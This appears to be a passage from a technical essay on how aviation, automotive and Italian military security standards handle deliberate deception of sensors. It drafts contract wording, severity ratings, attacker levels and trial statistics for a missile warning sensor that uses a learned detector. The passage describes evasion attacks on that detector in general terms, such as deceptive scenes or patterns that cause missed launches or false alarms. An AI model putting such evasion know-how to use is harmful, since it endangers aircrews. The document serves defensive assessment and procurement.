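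The rating then depends on the method used. One method in the standard rates attacks by the access they need, with network attacks the most feasible and physical attacks the least. An assessor who calls the patch physical would give it a very low rating, although the attacker never needs to touch the car. Another method rates attacks by the time, expertise, product knowledge, opportunity and equipment they need. It suits the patch better because it distinguishes designing the pattern, which is difficult, from putting it in place, which is easy.

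ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when a car has no fault but its design is not good enough for the situation, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. It excludes malicious attacks because its scope leaves out cybersecurity threats. A road sign half covered by leaves therefore falls under ISO 21448, but the security rules cover a sign that somebody has altered to deceive a camera.

ISO 21448 excludes attacks on a car's sensors, much as section 25.1309 excludes sabotage, but car makers are also subject to a security regulation that names sensor manipulation. If an aircraft maker excludes the same attack from its safety analysis, the aviation security standard may also exclude it on the grounds that it is physical. The car rules don't bind aircraft makers, but the annex to Regulation 155 shows that regulators can name the threat without first deciding whether it is electronic.

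### Comparing the requirements

| Requirement | What it covers | What it leaves out | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 25.1309 | Failures, development errors and accidental scenes, including those that affect both detectors | Sabotage and similar intentional acts, according to the FAA's guidance | Failure analysis, justified probabilities and proof of independence |
| HIRF protection | Disturbance of electronics by specified radio fields | Light, heat, printed patterns, convincing false signals and specially tuned attacks | Exposure and current-injection tests, or justified analysis or similarity |
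| EASA's concept paper | Security risks specific to machine learning, including evasion | A clear answer on physical scenes, since it refers back to AMC 20-42 | Risk assessment, documented mitigation and verification that it works |
| EASA's first proposed AI rules | General trustworthiness of AI in aviation | Cybersecurity, according to the DO-326A committee's minutes | Not yet settled for aircraft approval |
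| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Development of models trained before installation | Public wording does not settle whether it covers adversarial inputs | Expected to include specifications, data records and model verification |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cyber threats to cars, including manipulation of sensor information | Aircraft, and any specific mention of patterns in front of cameras | Approved security management, risk assessment and tests of the protections |
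| ISO/SAE 21434 | Deliberate attacks on a car's electrical and electronic systems | A specific requirement on sensor spoofing | Threat analysis, feasibility ratings and validation |
| ISO 21448 | Inadequate performance by cars without a fault | Cybersecurity threats | Analysis and testing of known and newly discovered driving situations |

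## Writing a wider threat definition for a military warning sensor

A military buyer can write its own threat definition into a contract without waiting for the DO-326A committee to revise the civil one. Italy's military airworthiness authority did part of this in July 2020, when the Ministero della Difesa's directive on cyber security for air systems included both IUEI and intentional electromagnetic interference (IEMI) as cyber threats.

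The directive's definition of IUEI still excludes "physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming", so only the second term, IEMI, widens the threat definition. The directive uses an international electrical engineering definition of IEMI, which requires the interference to be "for terrorist or criminal purposes". Those words are odd in a military document because, read literally, they exclude an enemy's armed forces, and anyone borrowing the definition should delete them.

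### The Italian method

Engineers normally study failures either by listing how each part can fail or by starting from an unwanted event, such as loss of control, and working back to its possible causes. The directive adds attacks to both methods, so that threat conditions appear beside failure conditions.

If intelligence services or the contract have described the threat, the engineers begin with that description. If not, they assume that the unwanted event has happened and trace every route an attacker could have taken to cause it. In that case they must consider at least seven kinds of attack: supply-chain attacks, malware, data injection, altered firmware, barrages that exhaust a system, misuse of communication links, and network attacks. "Data injection" might be stretched to cover a false signal at a sensor, but the rest of the list concerns code and networks.

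The directive's first certification criterion is that no single vulnerability may lead to a catastrophic event if attacked. If one stolen password would let an attacker replace the flight-control software, the design fails, however well the airbase guards the password. Like the civil rule on single failures, the criterion avoids estimating a probability. The directive calls such an estimate "problematic" for an attack because an intelligent person chooses the time and the method.

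The directive also defines vulnerability broadly: the term can include any weakness that exposes a system's information or functions to a threat. A learned detector's tendency to misjudge certain scenes fits that definition. But the directive covers only two threats, IUEI and IEMI, so the weakness matters under this criterion only if someone can exploit it through one of them.

A third method is much rougher. Italian engineers assume a number of possible catastrophic events for each type of aircraft, 100 for a combat aircraft. The directive suggests adding 15% to this number to allow for electronic attack when there are no statistics. If engineers divide an overall safety limit equally among the events, each event's share falls by about 13%. This makes the failure analysis slightly stricter but does nothing to stop an attack. According to the directive, no technical rationale for the added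 number is available yet.

### Why Italy added electromagnetic attacks and then set most of them aside

The directive treats IEMI as a special kind of high-intensity radiated field (HIRF), so an applicant extends the existing HIRF assessment and does not need a separate one. The applicant adds protection against a new signal only if intelligence or the contract has defined that signal. Otherwise, the directive assumes that the ordinary HIRF values are sufficient for IEMI.

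The authority knew that electromagnetic pulses could disable equipment and could also change a processor's clock frequency, the instruction it fetches or the value of a variable. The directive describes these attacks on processors as feasible in a laboratory but not against a flying aircraft, because they need too much precision and power.

This reasoning is sound for a fast aircraft at a distance from the attacker. It is weaker for a helicopter hovering near a tree line, and weaker still for an aircraft parked near a fence. It also doesn't apply to light and heat. An electromagnetic attacker has to force energy through a metal skin into wiring designed to keep it out, whereas a missile warning sensor has a window and is built to detect a faint source kilometers away.

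The directive does not mention decoys or scenes arranged to deceive a sensor. It uses the word "deceive" for what a defender does to mislead an attacker. Its separate part on mission assurance, which covers whether an aircraft can complete its task under cyberattack, expressly excludes electromagnetic activities. An Italian engineer who followed the directive would therefore consider IEMI when assessing whether the aircraft is safe to fly, but could ignore it when assessing whether the mission will succeed.

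### The 2025 edition and other military criteria

The regulation behind the directive has since changed. Ministero della Difesa's *Criteria for the Definition of the Airworthiness Requirements* (2025), dated 9 January, has one annex on IUEI and another on IEMI. The IUEI annex defines the term differently from all the civil versions. Its definition covers any event that results from an "intentional unauthorised action" and could affect airworthiness. It adds that any attempt to use a vulnerability to change an aircraft system's confidentiality, integrity or availability "could be considered an IUEI".

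That definition does not exclude physical attacks or jamming. Someone who arranges a scene to exploit a detector's weakness is trying to damage the integrity of its output, so the definition's last sentence supports the broad reading better than DO-326A does. The annex then weakens that support by adopting EASA's AMC 20-42 and its standards as the means of compliance, including ED-202A, which has a narrower definition. An applicant can at least raise the conflict with the authority, which reserves the right to ask for more work on matters of military interest.

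The annex on IEMI gives two reasons for concern. Equipment that can generate interfering energy is cheap, and electronic flight controls and sensors that are susceptible to it are increasingly common. The annex distinguishes IEMI from accidental interference by its intent, the unknown features of its source and its unusual entry points. But the Ministero della Difesa repeats the old conclusion that many of these attacks are not currently applicable, this time on the grounds that an aircraft is far from the source and exposed only briefly. The annex also sets aside jamming and general disturbance to concentrate on pulses that cause errors in software or encryption.

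European forces share a handbook, MAWA Forum's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2018), which the Italian regulation uses as its guideline. The regulation quotes three criteria from an edition published earlier in 2018. The criterion for communications requires integrity "including security", while those for navigation and for surveillance and identification require integrity without mentioning security. This difference fits the general pattern of treating security as a property of links, though it is weak evidence. In a presentation, the European Defence Agency listed an update of the handbook among its work in progress (EDA, 2025).

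Britain's rule for aircraft in service, *Cyber Security for Airworthiness and Air Safety*, is also built on IUEI, while a companion rule covers design. The in-service rule requires operators to follow DO-355A and the defense ministry's security manual. It applies to weapon and intelligence systems as well as ground equipment. Operators have to learn how a system normally behaves so they can recognize an anomaly as a possible attack. Knowing this would help if a warning sensor kept reporting launches over one valley, though the rule does not mention sensor deception.

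Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) uses the narrower 2014 wording. The requirements in DASA's *Cyber Security* are only recommendations for now, but it makes two points that a buyer of a warning sensor can use. An earlier approval may not carry over if the aircraft's configuration, role or environment changes, and moving a civil assessment to a combat aircraft changes all three. Australian safety law also requires designers to eliminate risk or reduce it below an agreed level if they reasonably can.

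DASA also tried to compare the American services. In about 2021 it could not determine how the US Air Force or the US Army protected aircraft safety from cyber threats, and it had too little information to treat the US Navy's program as equivalent to DO-326A. The American military handbook *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014) has sections on electromagnetic effects, system safety and software, but none with cyber security in its title. A buyer will therefore find no ready-made military clause on deceptive scenes in the public record.

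### What changes for a missile warning sensor

A missile warning sensor detects the ultraviolet or infrared light of an approaching missile. Its software has to distinguish the missile from fires, sunlight on water and other bright sources. If it classifies a source as a missile, it alerts the crew and may release flares automatically. Suppose an air force wants a new sensor that uses a learned detector for this classification, and the buyer proposes to borrow DO-326A for the security assessment.

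A military definition should first drop the word "unauthorized". Deceiving the other side's sensors is a normal part of war, and the enemy needs nobody's permission to do it, whereas on a civil airfield it is at least arguable who may put what in front of a camera. The buyer also doesn't need to estimate how often someone will attempt such deception, because it should assume that a capable enemy will try whenever it can.

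Severity needs a more thorough revision. Under the Italian directive, airworthiness engineers judge a threat condition "in isolation". Applied strictly, this rule leads to the absurd result that a warning sensor that misses a launch has no effect on safety, because the aircraft flies just as well without a warning and the missile is outside the analysis. The directive's mission scale is more useful, since it runs from minor effects through two degrees of degradation to a mission that the crew has to abort. But it rates only effects on the mission, so it doesn't cover a crew that completes its mission and is shot down on the way home.

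False alarms can also leave an aircraft undefended. Each may waste a few flares, and repeated alarms may use up the supply or lead the crew to switch the system off before the next missile arrives. An enemy who can trigger false alarms therefore does not need to hide a launch from the detector.

As in the infrared experiments, lowering the detection threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. If the contract limits only missed launches, a supplier can meet it with a sensor that reacts to almost everything. Limiting only false alarms would allow a sensor that hardly reacts at all. The contract therefore has to limit both for the same software at the same setting.

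### An illustrative draft

The wording below is an illustration, not a tested clause, and no authority has approved it. The scope could read:

> The contractor shall assess every deliberate human act that could cause the warning system to miss a missile launch, report it late or in the wrong place, or report one that did not happen. Such acts include (a) IUEI, as defined in DO-326A; (b) IEMI, whatever the attacker's purpose; and (c) presenting a signal, object or scene to the sensor, whether or not it emits energy and whether or not the sensor measures it correctly. The exclusions in DO-326A do not limit (b) or (c). If the contractor excludes an act, it shall either name another requirement that covers it or obtain the customer's written acceptance of the risk.

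Item (c) is the most important part of the definition. Its two "whether or not" phrases remove the distinctions between a projector and a painted sheet, and between a false measurement and a correct one that the detector misclassifies, which made the civil cases hard to classify. The word "deliberate" keeps accidental fires and reflections out of the security assessment, although the sensor's ordinary performance tests must still include them. The last sentence prevents an attack from being left out of two assessments because the assessors working on each assume that the other covers it.

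The draft has two threat conditions:

1. A deliberate act prevents the system from giving a correct warning of a real launch in time for the crew or the countermeasures to respond.
2. A deliberate act causes the system to report a launch that has not happened.

A buyer could rate their effects as follows. The ratings are plausible judgments for a transport aircraft and would differ for other types.

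| Result of the deception | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on the mission | Draft severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real launch missed, reported too late or placed in the wrong direction | Possible loss of the aircraft | Abort | Catastrophic |
| Repeated false alarms | No flares left, or the crew switches the system off | Abort or highly degraded | Hazardous, or catastrophic where a real launch is likely to follow |
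| One false alarm near the ground or in formation | Sudden maneuver with a risk of collision | Degraded | Hazardous |
| One false alarm at a safe height | A few flares used, crew distracted | Minor | Minor |

The directive's method for assessing the attacker needs adapting. Analysts score attacker attributes such as experience, knowledge of the system and available means, divide each score by its maximum, and add up the results. They do the same for the system's exposure, using attributes such as its architecture, known vulnerabilities and existing protections. They then use a table to convert the two totals into one of five likelihood levels, from unlikely to frequent.

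The table is not much help for this sensor. Where exposure is very high, it rates even the least capable attacker's chance of causing the threat condition as "likely", and that of anyone of medium capability or above as "frequent". The directive treats the attacker's capability as fixed and has designers reduce exposure, but a warning sensor has to keep watching the ground. The scoring would give designers credit for adding protections behind the window, but it would not show whether those protections work against deception.

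The draft therefore bases the difficulty of the tests on the attacker's level. The directive's mission section sorts attackers into four lettered levels by know-how and access to information, and the draft can use the same letters.

| Level | Attacker | What the test team may use |
|---|---|---|
| D | Relies on public information and ordinary equipment | Published descriptions of the sensor |
| C | Can reverse-engineer equipment and build special sources | A similar sensor, but not this one |
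| B | Highly skilled, with help from an insider | Design documents and limited trials against the real sensor |
| A | A state with time, money and stolen or captured material | A copy of the detector and repeated trials against it |

A buyer who expects to face a well-equipped state should ask for tests at level A. These tests cost more, but tests at level D alone would mostly show that the sensor resists attackers who are unlikely to have missiles.

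The no-single-vulnerability criterion can then apply to the whole warning system. The design fails the criterion if one deceptive scene can defeat the learned detector and nothing else aboard can detect the missile. To meet it, the supplier could add a sensor that works on a different principle, such as a small radar. A second copy of the detector would not be enough.

### The evidence to ask for

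Before any trials, the supplier and the buyer should agree on a dated list of the deceptions to be tested. The list should draw on both intelligence and an independent team that knows how the sensor's defenses work. The details belong in a classified annex. The directive suggests a secret marking for specific vulnerabilities, the means of attacking them and their effects. An unclassified clause can refer to the annex without describing its contents.

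The buyer could then ask for:

- a record of the scenes used to train the detector, and proof that the test scenes were not among them;
- trials of genuine launches and ordinary backgrounds without any deception, for comparison;
- separate deception trials for missed launches and for false alarms, with the software and threshold intended for service;
- a comparison of laboratory results with a smaller number of outdoor trials;
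- an account of every deception that succeeded, including those the supplier later fixed.

Testers will not fire hundreds of missiles at an aircraft, so most trials of its warning system will use equipment that presents artificial scenes to the real sensor. The outdoor trials show whether those scenes are realistic enough. This is worth checking because, in the research on printed patches, attacks that worked on a computer were often much less effective outdoors. For a warning system, it would be worse if the laboratory failed to reproduce a deception that works in the field.

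Suppose the agreed test has 300 trials of one kind, and no deception succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

If deceptions succeeded 1% of the time, 300 trials in a row would all fail in about one test program in 20. So if none of the 300 deceptions succeeds, the buyer can state with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. A single success raises that upper limit to about 1.6%. If the supplier repairs the weakness and wants to make the original claim again, it needs 300 new trials without a success, because the old ones tested a different detector.

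The 300 trials also have to be independent. Suppose the team prepares 30 deceptions and tries each one ten times. If each deception either always works or never does, the repetitions add almost nothing, and the team has effectively run 30 trials. The same formula then gives an upper limit of about 9.5%. Repetitions still help check whether results are stable, but the supplier should not count them as separate deceptions. Splitting the 300 trials equally between missed launches and false alarms also raises the limit, to about 2% for each.

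More importantly, the figure applies only to attacks like those tried. The calculation treats the 300 deceptions as a random sample of what the sensor will meet, but an enemy will look for a kind the test team did not think of and use it every time. That kind of deception could succeed 90% of the time without contradicting the test, and more trials of the kinds already tested would not rule this out. A requirement of one in a billion, as in civil safety analysis, would be meaningless here. The buyer should ask for the tested limit together with the list of deceptions.

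The result also expires, because the directive reopens the security analysis when the aircraft changes or the threat changes significantly. Under the directive, updates that add no equipment "may" need a new vulnerability assessment, and a retrained detector would probably fall into this category. For a learned detector, the contract should replace "may" with "shall", because retraining can alter the response to scenes unrelated to the reason for the update.

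### Can a security team finish this work?

A security engineer could fairly object that the draft gives the team an endless task, because nobody can list every scene that might mislead a detector. A supplier may respond by raising its price sharply, or by writing a few general paragraphs about deception and declaring the risk acceptable. The team may also lack the skills, since people who test networks rarely know much about infrared sensors, while the air force probably has electronic warfare specialists who do.

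The objection is correct about item (c) on its own, because "every deliberate act" has no limit, and a contract that stopped there would invite this behavior. The rest of the draft supplies limits that a supplier can price: two threat conditions, one attacker level, a dated list of deceptions and a fixed number of trials. The customer accepts the risk outside those limits. The Italian authority similarly limited its own extension to electromagnetic signals that intelligence or the contract had defined. The weakness of that approach is that an unknown signal then counts as covered by the ordinary HIRF values. The draft should record unknown deceptions as an open risk.

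The question of skills is simpler because the definition does not have to specify who runs the trials. The electronic warfare specialists can run them, but the security team still needs to see the results because the two kinds of attack can support each other. For example, stealing the detector's model file can move an attacker from level C to level A. A network assessment that ignores the sensor may rate the theft as a loss of confidential data with little effect on safety.

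If the air force already has a survivability specification with demanding deception tests, it may be better to leave the DO-326A definition alone and refer to those tests. Two specifications with different lists and pass marks would cause more trouble than they prevented. The wider definition is worth adding when nobody else is responsible for deception testing, which is more likely when a buyer adapts a civil camera system for military use than when it orders a traditional warning sensor from a specialist supplier.
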